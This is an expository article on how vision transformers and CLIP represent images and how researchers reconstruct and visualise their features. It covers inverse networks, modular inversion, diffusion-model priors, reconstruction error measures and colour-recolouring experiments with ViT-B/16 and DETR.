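# What vision transformers encode: reconstructing and visualising their features, and how training on labels differs from training on captions in CLIP

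## Vision transformers, two ways of training them, and four meanings of "encodes"

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, represents them as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and repeatedly updates each vector using information from the others. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which applied the transformer, already the standard network for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Vision transformers now classify photographs, locate objects and process images for models that answer questions about pictures.

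The network represents a photograph as about 150,000 numbers at each layer, and nothing indicates what any one of them stands for. Researchers can investigate this by making pictures. They reconstruct the original photograph from the numbers, or they synthesise an image that makes a chosen number as large as possible or that fits a chosen caption. How to interpret such a picture depends on how the network was built and trained, and on which meaning of "encodes" is intended.

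### One image through ViT-B/16

A photograph of a red stop sign at a street corner, stored at 224 × 224 pixels, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. ViT-B/16, the "Base" size of the design with patches 16 pixels wide, cuts the photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A linear map, whose weights the network learns in training, turns these values into a new vector that also has 768 numbers. The two sizes match by coincidence, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues copied the vector's width from the language model BERT, and their "Large" version uses 1,024.

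The network then adds a position embedding to each vector, a set of learned numbers specific to the patch's place in the grid. Before training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches have similar embeddings after training, so the network has learned the layout from data. The vector for one image patch at a given layer is called a patch token. The network also has a CLS token (short for "class") alongside the 196 patch tokens. This extra vector doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned values for every image.

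These 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward layer. In the attention step every token produces three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The network compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values. The softmax function rescales each row of the comparison into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token receives the sum of all the values under its weights. Twelve of these operations, called heads, run in parallel on vectors of 64 numbers each, and a linear map combines their results. Any token can therefore use information from any part of the image from the first block onwards.

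The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It widens the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values towards zero, and narrows the vector back to 768. The attention and feed-forward layers both add their results to the token instead of replacing it, so a value that enters early, such as the redness of a patch, can remain until the last block unless a later layer cancels it.

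The features of an image at a given layer are all the numbers the network computes for it there. A unit, which some papers call a neuron or a channel, is one coordinate of a layer's vectors. Unit 500 of a feed-forward layer, for example, has a value at each of the 197 tokens. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* that a 14 by 14 grid of 768-number tokens comes to 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the photograph had pixel values. The network therefore doesn't have to discard anything for lack of room, but experiments are needed to find out whether training leads it to discard the colour of the sign.

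In the finished classifier, the classification head is a single linear layer that turns the CLS token into one score per class. Most of the processing seems to happen in the patch tokens, and the CLS token collects the result in the last block. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, cut the CLS token off from the patches in the first 11 blocks, then inserted the same value for every image at the twelfth. The network still classified 78.61% of the validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% when intact.

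### Training on labels and training on captions

Training sets the weights, which the architecture does not fix, through small repeated adjustments that lower a number called the loss. The two families of networks are trained with different losses.

Under label supervision, the network learns to name the class of each image from a fixed list. The usual list is that of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. If the head gives class k the score s<sub>k</sub>, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss for an image whose correct class is y is the cross-entropy:

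$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{s_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is about 6.9 if the network spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 classes, and about 0.1 if it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. ImageNet has no class for stop signs. The nearest is "street sign", so the redness of the sign affects the loss only as far as it helps to separate street signs from the other 999 classes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got their best results by training first on datasets with more classes, either ImageNet-21k (14 million images, 21,000 classes) or JFT, Google's in-house collection of 303 million images in 18,000 classes. When trained on ImageNet alone, their networks were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, the older design that slides small filters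 across the image.

Language supervision replaces the list of labels with captions. The best-known model trained this way is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and included at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder can be a ViT-B/16 almost identical to the one above. In that version, each encoder ends in a linear map to 512 numbers, and CLIP rescales both vectors to length 1. The dot product of an image vector x and a caption vector y is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

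Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to write out the caption word by word, and found it slow to learn. Matching whole captions to images worked far more efficiently. For a batch of N pairs, the contrastive loss, as Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

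The left-hand term is the cross-entropy for picking image i's caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is the cross-entropy for picking caption i's image out of all the images. CLIP's batches hold 32,768 pairs, so Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a new classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

CLIP also learns the factor t, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. It starts at about 14, and the training procedure caps it at 100. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 with its image and every other caption in the batch has 0.2. The right caption gets a probability of about 0.0001 when t is 14 and about 0.4 when t is 100. The similarities affect these probabilities only through the gap of 0.1 between the right caption and the others.

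If a stop sign's caption is "a red stop sign in the rain" and the batch contains no other street signs, the loss can be low whether or not the image vector registers the colour. If the batch also contains "a faded stop sign", colour helps to tell the two apart. Training on captions can therefore push a network to register colour, weather or written words, whereas ImageNet's labels name only kinds of thing. How strongly it does so depends on what people write in their captions. Zhai and colleagues note a flaw in the scheme: the loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even those that fit the image well.

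Once trained, CLIP can classify images without a classification head. The user puts each class name into a caption, such as "A photo of a stop sign.", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. However, CLIP differs from a ViT trained on ImageNet in the amount and kind of its training images as well as in its use of captions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

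Self-supervised training uses neither labels nor captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, DINO, in which a "student" network is given one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network given another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. SigLIP, by Zhai and colleagues, trains on image-caption pairs as CLIP does, but learns to classify each possible pairing separately as a match or not. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds caption writing, a student-teacher loss like DINO's, and the prediction of features for hidden patches.

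### Does the network encode the colour of the sign?

Someone who asks this may want to know whether the colour can be recovered from the features. Information is recoverable if some procedure can read it out of the features, whether or not the network uses it. Such procedures include a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to tell red signs from green ones while the network's weights stay frozen, and feature inversion, which reconstructs the whole image. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) used an inverse network, a second network that learns to turn features back into images. They recoloured a stop sign green, ran the photograph through two label-trained models and reconstructed it from several depths. In the reconstructions from ViT-B/16, the sign was still green after the last block. The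 other model was DETR, a transformer that takes the output of a convolutional network, draws boxes around objects and names them. In its reconstructions, the green faded in the middle stages and the sign was red in the later ones.

That red cannot have come from the photograph. DETR's features at that depth apparently retain the presence of a stop sign but not its colour, and the inversion method, which learned from ordinary photographs, supplies the usual colour. A reconstruction always combines what the features hold with what the inversion method adds, and a red sign looks the same whichever of them the red came from.

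Activation maximisation looks for what excites a unit most. Ghiasi and colleagues start from random noise rather than a photograph, and change the image step by step to raise the sum of one unit's values over all the patches. According to Rathjens and colleagues, this shows the prototype that a unit responds to, while inversion shows what the network has kept of a particular input. For a unit that responds to stop signs, the synthesised image might be full of saturated red octagons. It wouldn't show whether a green sign excites the unit nine-tenths as much or not at all, because a maximum doesn't show how the response falls off for other images. A colourless image also wouldn't establish that the network has lost the colour, which could be in other units.

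Caption inversion changes an image step by step until CLIP's vector for it matches the vector of a chosen caption. This can't be done with a ViT trained on labels alone, because it has no text encoder. For the caption "a stop sign", the resulting image would probably be red, even though the caption doesn't mention the colour, because the signs in the training photographs are red. That would show how CLIP links words with appearances, but CLIP could still place a green sign close to the caption. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images and looked for pairs of images to which only one of the models gave very similar vectors. The pairs that only CLIP put close together tended to share a kind of object or a written word, while those that only DINO put close together tended to share colours or style. A red and a green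 stop sign share both the object and the word STOP, so CLIP may well give them similar vectors even if the image it matches best to the caption is bright red.

Used information, meaning what the network uses to decide, is a separate matter again. It is whatever changes the output when someone alters it inside the network. A cruder test is to alter the photograph. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured entire images, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell, while DETR detected objects as well as before. This agrees with the reconstructions, in which ViT kept the false colour and DETR dropped it. But the test covered all kinds of objects, and a recoloured photograph is unusual in many respects at once, so the result does not establish that ViT relies on red to recognise a stop sign. Not all detectors behave like DETR, either. *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (Riya, Hoque and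 colleagues, 2023) reported a notable drop in the accuracy of YOLOv7, a detector without a transformer, when the colour, shape, background and other properties of traffic signs were altered, though that overall result does not isolate the effect of colour.

In a label-trained ViT, the gap between recoverable and used information comes partly from the architecture, because the classification head takes only the CLS token as input. The 196 patch tokens that leave the twelfth block may hold the green of the recoloured sign in enough detail for an inverse network to reconstruct it, but setting them all to zero at that point would not change any class score. The colour can affect the decision only if, by then, it has reached the CLS token or influenced other information that did.

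## How an image is reconstructed from a transformer's features

Let Φ(x) be the features a network computes for an image x at some layer. Given the features Φ<sub>0</sub> of a photograph, feature inversion searches for an image x with Φ(x) = Φ<sub>0</sub>. There may be one such image or many, and inversion methods differ mainly in how they choose among them.

Different images can have the same features. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the encoder keeps only their sum. The images (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then all have the feature 1, so the feature alone isn't enough to tell which of them the encoder received. Any method that picks one relies on an image prior, an assumption about images such as that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 or that neighbouring pixels are similar.

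### Equal counts do not make an encoder invertible

The patch tokens of ViT-B/16 contain as many numbers as the photograph (14 × 14 × 768 = 224 × 224 × 3), but this doesn't guarantee that the photograph can be recovered from them. An encoder that turns two pixel values, a and b, into a + b and 2(a + b) also produces as many numbers as it receives, yet it loses the difference between a and b. If a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 255, however, the single number a + 256b is enough to recover both.

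*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a language model that reads from left to right almost surely gives any two different prompts different vectors at the last token, even though a single vector has to represent the entire prompt. The result covers a finite set of prompts and doesn't carry over directly to image encoders. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) describes the remaining obstacles to inversion as geometric, so inversion in practice depends on how far apart the vectors are.

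Distance matters because real features and real decoders contain small errors. An encoder that turns (a, b) into a + b and 0.001(a − b) has an exact inverse, but recovering the difference means multiplying the second number by 1,000. An error of 0.001 in that number can turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). Such a map is ill-conditioned, and so is the patch embedding of ViT-B/16, the linear map that turns each patch into a token. Rathjens and colleagues found that its exact inverse magnified small errors too much to be useful, so they trained a small network to invert it instead.

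### Searching in pixel space

The most direct method treats the pixels as unknowns and adjusts them until the features fit. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and minimised

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0\rVert^2} \;+\; \lambda_\alpha \sum_{i,j} |x_{i,j}|^6 \;+\; \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

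The fraction measures how far the candidate's features are from the target. The sum of sixth powers keeps pixel values from growing too large, and the last sum, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The two factors λ set the strength of these penalties. In the two-pixel case, the sixth powers rule out (3, −2). With β = 2, total variation is lower for (0.5, 0.5) than for any other image with the same sum, because its two pixels are equal.

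At each step, backpropagation computes how the objective would change with each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Each step also includes nine-tenths of the previous step's change to the pixels, which speeds up the descent. The method needs no training, but it takes hundreds of steps for every image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied it to a close copy of AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012. With a weak total variation penalty at the last layer, the remaining error in the features averaged 5.3% of the typical distance between the features of two different photographs. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the error rose to 8.5%. They used the strong penalty for their pictures at that depth despite the larger error, because the weak one gave images that hardly looked like photographs. Repeated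 runs also gave different images for the same features. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers showed several flamingos or parts of them, in varying positions and sizes.

### Training a network to do the inversion

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with an inverse network f, which produces an image from the features in a single pass. Its training data are photographs paired with their features, and its loss is the average squared error in the pixels:

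$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(\Phi(x))\rVert^2$$

This loss compares images rather than features, which the search in pixel space compares. It contains no explicit penalty, because the inverse network learns its prior from the training photographs. Once trained, the network takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for the search.

The loss determines what a perfect inverse network would return. Take all the photographs that share the features Φ<sub>0</sub>, weighted by how common they are. For any answer c, the expected squared error is the spread of these photographs around their mean, plus the squared distance between that mean and c. Only the distance depends on the answer, so the best answer is the mean itself:

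$$f^*(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x \mid \Phi(x)=\Phi_0\,\right]$$

Suppose the two-pixel data contain (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, and the features don't distinguish them. The squared-error decoder then returns (0.5, 0.5), an image that never occurs in the data, with a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. In a photograph, the same averaging produces blur or patches of grey. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much the features leave undetermined about the image.

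That reading can fail when some images are much more common than others. If nine out of ten images in the data are (1, 0), the same decoder returns (0.9, 0.1), with an error of only 0.09 per pixel. The result is nearly crisp, but the feature is 1 for every image in the data, so it carries no information about which pixel is bright. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this effect when they inverted hand-designed descriptors of edges and textures computed from greyscale images. Their networks still produced colour pictures, often with the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees. Areas were grey where the content gave no clue to their colour, and occasionally a colour was wrong.

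A reconstruction can also be poor because the method missed information that the features contain. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deeper layers of AlexNet lost the colours and positions of objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered both from the same layers, and even reproduced the colour of a recoloured apple from the final class scores. The results probably differ because colour changes these features only slightly. A search that allows an error of several percent can miss such small differences, but a network trained on many photographs can use them.

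Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with those of the inverse network, with reconstruction as the only goal. Reconstructions from the deeper layers improved greatly, and those from the fifth layer became almost perfect. The two networks therefore had enough capacity to preserve the image, and the improvement gives an estimate of how much information AlexNet discards when it is trained to classify.

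Inverse networks for vision transformers follow the same scheme. The one by Allakhverdov and colleagues passes the grid of patch tokens through four transformer blocks, then through layers that enlarge the grid to the size of the image. They trained it on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and kept the encoder frozen. Before inversion they rescaled every token to length 1, so the reconstructions can't show information stored only in the tokens' lengths. Reconstruction quality depends on the photographs in the training data as well as on the information the features preserve, as the two-pixel example shows, although Allakhverdov and colleagues treat it as a direct measure of that information. Comparisons between encoders are safer than single scores, provided that the inverse networks have the same design and training images.

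### Inverting one stage at a time

An inverse network for a deep layer has to undo everything the encoder did up to that point, and a study of several layers needs a separate network for each. The modular method of Rathjens and colleagues divides the encoder into stages and inverts each of them separately. Let x<sub>0</sub> be the image and x<sub>j</sub> the features after stage j. An inverse module g<sub>j</sub> learns to estimate the input of stage j from its output, with the loss

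$$L_j = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{j-1} - g_j(x_j)\rVert^2$$

To reconstruct the image from stage j, the method applies the modules one after another, beginning with the deepest:

$$\hat{x}_0 = (g_1 \circ g_2 \circ \cdots \circ g_j)(x_j)$$

The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose that the encoder has p parameters in n stages of equal size, and that an inverse is as large as the part it inverts. The classic method then needs a network of size p/n for the first stage, one of size 2p/n for the second, and so on up to p. The modular method needs n modules of size p/n:

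$$\text{classic: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,\frac{p}{n} = \frac{np+p}{2}, \qquad \text{modular: } n\cdot\frac{p}{n} = p$$

With four equal stages, the classic method would need two and a half times as many parameters as the modular one. Inverting DETR, an object detector, took 358 million parameters and 114 minutes per pass through the training data with the classic method, and 96 million parameters and 51 minutes with the modular one. For ViT-B/16, the classic method used 87 million parameters and the modular one 86 million. Rathjens and colleagues divided that model into only two stages, the patch embedding and the 12 blocks, and the patch embedding is so small that sharing its inverse saves almost no parameters.

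The modular method also produces different images from the classic method. A perfect classic decoder returns the average of all the images that fit the features, while a perfect inverse module returns the average of the fitting features one stage earlier, and the next module builds an image from that average. Because the modules are nonlinear, the result usually differs from the average image. In the experiments on DETR, the classic method filled gaps with grey, while the modular method produced more saturated colours and more recognisable objects. Each module is trained on the encoder's true features, but in use it receives the previous module's estimate, so errors can accumulate from stage to stage.

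All 12 blocks of ViT-B/16 work with tokens of the same shape, so a module trained on the last block's output can also be applied to tokens from an earlier block. Rathjens and colleagues found that the reconstructed images get worse the further that block is from the one the module was trained on. Poor reconstructions from the middle of the network may therefore result from using the module on a block it wasn't trained on, rather than from a loss of information.

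### What the error measures reward

Whether grey patches are better or worse than plausible guesses depends on the measure. For the two-pixel data in which (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common, a second decoder could return one of these two images at random. Half the time it would be right, and half the time both pixels would be wrong by 1, so its expected squared error would be 0.5 per pixel, twice that of the decoder that returns grey. Yet its images would all be sharp, and any of them could have come from the data. Because the feature is always 1, a decoder without access to it could do equally well, so sharpness is not evidence that the features have retained anything.

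The factor of two holds generally. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes that a decoder sampling from all the images consistent with its input, in proportion to their probability, has exactly twice the smallest possible expected squared error. This is because the original and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected squared distance between two such draws is twice the variance. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that when the input doesn't determine the image, accuracy and realism conflict under any measure of error. Past a certain limit, making reconstructions more accurate on average also makes them easier to distinguish from real photographs.

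Five measures are common in work on feature inversion. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

M is the largest possible pixel value, 1 or 255. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels, so the grey decoder in the example scores 6 decibels and the random one scores 3.

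The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images x and y in small windows, using their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ<sub>xy</sub>. The small constants c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> prevent division by zero:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

A high score requires similar brightness and contrast, and light and dark areas in the same places. A flat grey window has no covariance with the original, so it scores close to 0 wherever the original has strong contrast. In the two-pixel example, the random decoder scores 1 when it is right and about −1 when it is wrong. Both decoders therefore average about 0, although their squared errors differ by a factor of two.

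Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is the distance between the features that another trained network computes for the two images. It penalises blur and missing texture more than small shifts in pixel values. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images instead of pairs. It takes the features that a trained classifier, Inception, computes for each collection, and compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

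$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Shuffling all the reconstructions, so that each one belongs to the wrong photograph, leaves the FID unchanged.

The table gives the averages that Rathjens and colleagues measured for the two kinds of inverse network. They tested ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and DETR on COCO, so only values in the same column can be meaningfully compared.

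| Measure | What scores well | ViT-B/16, last block: classic / modular | DETR, decoder: classic / modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE (lower is better) | pixel values close to the original, or a safe average | 0.0075 / 0.0094 | 0.064 / 0.094 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | the same as for MSE | 22.2 / 20.2 | 12.3 / 10.9 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | matching local brightness, contrast and pattern | 0.64 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.37 |
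| LPIPS (lower is better) | similar textures and parts | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.70 |
| FID (lower is better) | a collection that resembles real photographs | 34.8 / 43.6 | 309.5 / 156.1 |

The classic method is better on every measure for ViT-B/16. For DETR's decoder, it is better on the four measures that compare each reconstruction with its original, but the modular method is much better on FID. The modular reconstructions from the decoder show recognisable objects, yet their squared error is higher than that of the dataset's average image, a greyish picture with no recognisable objects.

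None of these measures reliably catches a small invented detail. *HalluGen* (2025), which studies false details in restored images, points out that learned perceptual measures combine errors over the whole image and respond weakly to a mistake in one place. For example, a sign of the wrong colour in an otherwise accurate street scene would barely change the score.

Visible structure in a reconstruction can also mislead. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) tests a method that sends a signal from the features of ViT-B/16 backwards through the network, with correction layers between the blocks. On 185 pictures of pets, the output's correlation with the original was 0.217 with trained correction layers and 0.009 with untrained ones. Its contrast was almost the same in both cases, at 0.081 and 0.069 of the original's.

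Rathjens and colleagues tested whether the choice of loss could explain why DETR's reconstructions shift objects towards their typical colours, as when the stop sign recoloured green came out red. They retrained the module that produces the final image, using SSIM and then LPIPS as the loss instead of squared error. The pictures differed in sharpness, but the colours still shifted in the same direction, so squared error in that module is unlikely to be the cause. The training photographs could still contribute, because they were the same for all versions and stop signs in them are normally red.

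### Diffusion models as image priors

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It produces a new picture that looks like a photograph by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. It is a much stronger image prior than total variation because it has learned from millions of pictures what objects, textures and lighting look like.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, used one to study a privacy risk. When a phone computes the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server, someone with access to the server may be able to reconstruct the photograph. Their method searches for a suitable starting noise v instead of searching for pixels. If D(v) is the picture that the diffusion model makes from v, and TV is total variation, the objective is

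$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; \lVert \Phi(D(\tilde v)) - \Phi_0\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(D(\tilde v)), \qquad \tilde v = \frac{v-\mathrm{mean}(v)}{\mathrm{std}(v)}$$

The rescaling keeps the starting noise in the range that the diffusion model was trained on. Each of the 1,500 steps runs the model through 20 rounds of noise removal, passes the resulting picture through the encoder, compares the features, and adjusts v.

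On 100 ImageNet photographs, this search reached a PSNR of 32.5 decibels from layer 5 of a base-sized ViT, while a search over pixels without any penalty reached 9.4. Sharpness alone can't explain the gain, since PSNR compares each picture with its original. The prior evidently guided the search to images that the pixel search could not find. At layer 8, however, the diffusion search failed on a set of photographs with plain backgrounds, reaching only 4.3 decibels. A uniform mid-grey picture would have done better, since it scores at least 6 against any photograph. The classic inverse network in the table reached 22.2 decibels from the last block of ViT-B/16. Although the two experiments used different photographs and model weights, the large difference suggests that the diffusion search failed to use information that was still in the features.

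Zhang and colleagues then gave the diffusion model a short description of the background, such as "blue sky" or "snow", and PSNR at layer 8 rose to 14.7. The description may have helped partly by specifying what to draw, and it may also have given the search a better starting point. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. In another example, the description of a yellow pickup at the roadside didn't match the vehicle in the photograph well, and the reconstruction got worse.

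Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, also used a diffusion model, but gave it the features directly as input. They left its weights unchanged and trained an additional network to steer it with the features of a classifier's last layer. They wanted a realistic picture with the same features as the original, though not necessarily the same pixels. One of their classifiers was SwinV2, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and progressively merges neighbouring patches. Its top class for the generated picture matched its top class for the original in 81% of cases, and the FID was 11.6.

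They repeated the experiment after averaging the features over all positions, which removes the layout of the image. The FID rose to 36.2, not far above the value of about 29 for pictures that the same diffusion model made from class names alone. But only 23% of the pictures kept the original's top class. The averaged features still determine the class, because SwinV2's own classification head computes it from them. So the decoder had the information it needed to preserve the class, but usually produced a natural-looking picture with a different top class.

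*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucinations as realistic details that are absent from the original image, and shows that perfect realism adds uncertainty to the error that no improvement in the decoder can remove. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy power, a quantity that grows with the spread of the possible values. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the original image once the decoder's input is known. If a decoder's pictures are indistinguishable from real ones, the uncertainty of its error is at least twice this value. A perfectly realistic decoder therefore has to invent details when the features leave much of the image undetermined, but realism adds no uncertainty when they determine the image completely, because the inherent uncertainty is then zero.

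Generating many pictures from the same features can show which details the generator invented. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a diffusion model to generate images from a network's output vector and ran it repeatedly with different noise. They treat whatever stays the same across the pictures as encoded and whatever varies as lost. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies the same rule to the averaged output of its encoder. The rule works in the two-pixel case with equally common images, because the bright pixel changes sides from one sample to the next.

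The rule is less reliable when the prior strongly favours one outcome. If every stop sign in the training photographs is red, all the samples will show a red sign, even if the features encode only that a sign is present. Variation can mislead too, because a decoder that makes poor use of its input, like the one for SwinV2's averaged features, will vary details that the features determine. Bordes and colleagues checked for this second problem by feeding the generated pictures back into the network. For DINO, the generated picture's vector was almost always closest to the original's. That test can't show whether the sign's red came from the features or the prior, because a network that doesn't encode colour gives red and green signs the same vector. Photographs that contradict the prior are more informative. If samples made from the features of a green stop sign are consistently green, the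 colour must have come from the features.

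## What reconstructions show about detail, colour and position at each depth

Rathjens and colleagues passed reconstructed images back through ViT-B/16, the network that supplied the features, to see whether it still recognised the objects. It correctly classified 84% of the images reconstructed from the patch embedding and 60% of those reconstructed from the output of the last block. The drop with depth was far larger for the object detector DETR. The study focuses on these two models but also covers DeiT III and Swin, two other transformers trained on labels.

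The class information is still present at the end of the last block, where the classification head uses the CLS token and the intact network classifies 84.84% of the images correctly. The fall from 84% to 60% occurs because some of that information is lost when the features are turned back into pixels, or when the network processes a slightly blurred picture unlike those it was trained on. The 60% is therefore a lower limit on what the last block preserves. It doesn't show where in the 12 blocks the detail fades, because the inverse module is less reliable on earlier blocks.

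DETR loses more information partly because of its design. DETR (2020) ends in a decoder that replaces the grid of image positions with 100 vectors of 256 numbers each. Each vector yields one box and one label, or the answer "no object". These 25,600 numbers have to represent a photograph that takes 921,600 numbers to store at 640 × 480 pixels. Training rewards the decoder for keeping each object's position and extent, since the box depends on them, but not for keeping the pattern on a shirt or the clouds behind an aeroplane.

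ViT-B/16 has no such bottleneck, because it keeps all its patch tokens through the last block. Much of its classification also doesn't require patches to exchange information, since a version without self-attention among the patch tokens reached 69.84% accuracy. A patch token can therefore be useful while mainly describing its own patch. This would help to explain why reconstructions from the last block still have most things in the right place, even though that block mixes the tokens more than earlier ones do.

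### Grey averages and saturated guesses

For DETR's decoder, the classic inverse network had the lower pixel error, while the modular one produced more recognisable objects. This can happen when, for example, the features establish that a car is present but not its colour. If a third of the cars in the training photographs are pure red, a third pure green and a third pure blue, the classic network returns the average, a grey car, as in the two-pixel example. Grey keeps the squared error low, but the car may not stand out from a grey road.

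The modular method averages features from one stage earlier instead of pixels. If one of those features encodes "a strongly coloured surface" and others encode the hue, averaging over the three cars keeps the strong-colour feature at full strength but leaves the hue ambiguous. The next module was trained only on real features, in which a strongly coloured surface always had a definite hue, so it may well produce a saturated colour, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

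If red cars are slightly more common than cars of other colours, the classic decoder produces a grey car with a faint red tint, while the modular chain may produce a fully red one. Saturated colours in a modular reconstruction can therefore make the features look more specific than they are.

### Objects in the wrong colour

In the recolouring experiment, the reconstructions from ViT-B/16 kept the false colour to the last block, while those from DETR drifted towards the object's typical colour. The ViT result is easier to interpret, because the inverse network's training photographs can't account for a green stop sign. The drift in DETR shows only that the inverse modules did not pass the colour on. The features may have lost it, or may still hold it in a weak form that the modules did not use. Each module's loss is the squared error in reconstructing the previous stage's features, so a direction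 in which those features vary little contributes little to the loss, even if the picture's colour depends on it. There is a precedent in AlexNet, where Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours that an earlier search had missed.

Rathjens and colleagues found that recolouring whole images reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 but not of DETR, which matches the reconstructions. If a red and a green sign give identical features at some stage of DETR, everything DETR computes from those features is identical too, so the colour can't change the detection. But a network can retain a colour without using it in its decision, so ViT's drop in accuracy doesn't follow from the reconstructions and is additional evidence that ViT uses colour.

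Two models are also a small sample. Since they differ in both their reconstructions and their behaviour, the two differences would match in direction half the time by chance. The models also differ in much besides colour. ViT-B/16 assigns a whole photograph to one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, while DETR finds objects from COCO's 80 categories. Colour helps to distinguish ImageNet's separate classes for lemons, oranges and Granny Smith apples. COCO has a single class for apples, so a detector trained on it has to give red and green apples the same label.

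Experiments suggest that other networks are sensitive to colour too. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, tested ResNet-34, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% when they removed the colour from the validation images, and it dropped sharply at some angles when they rotated all the hues.

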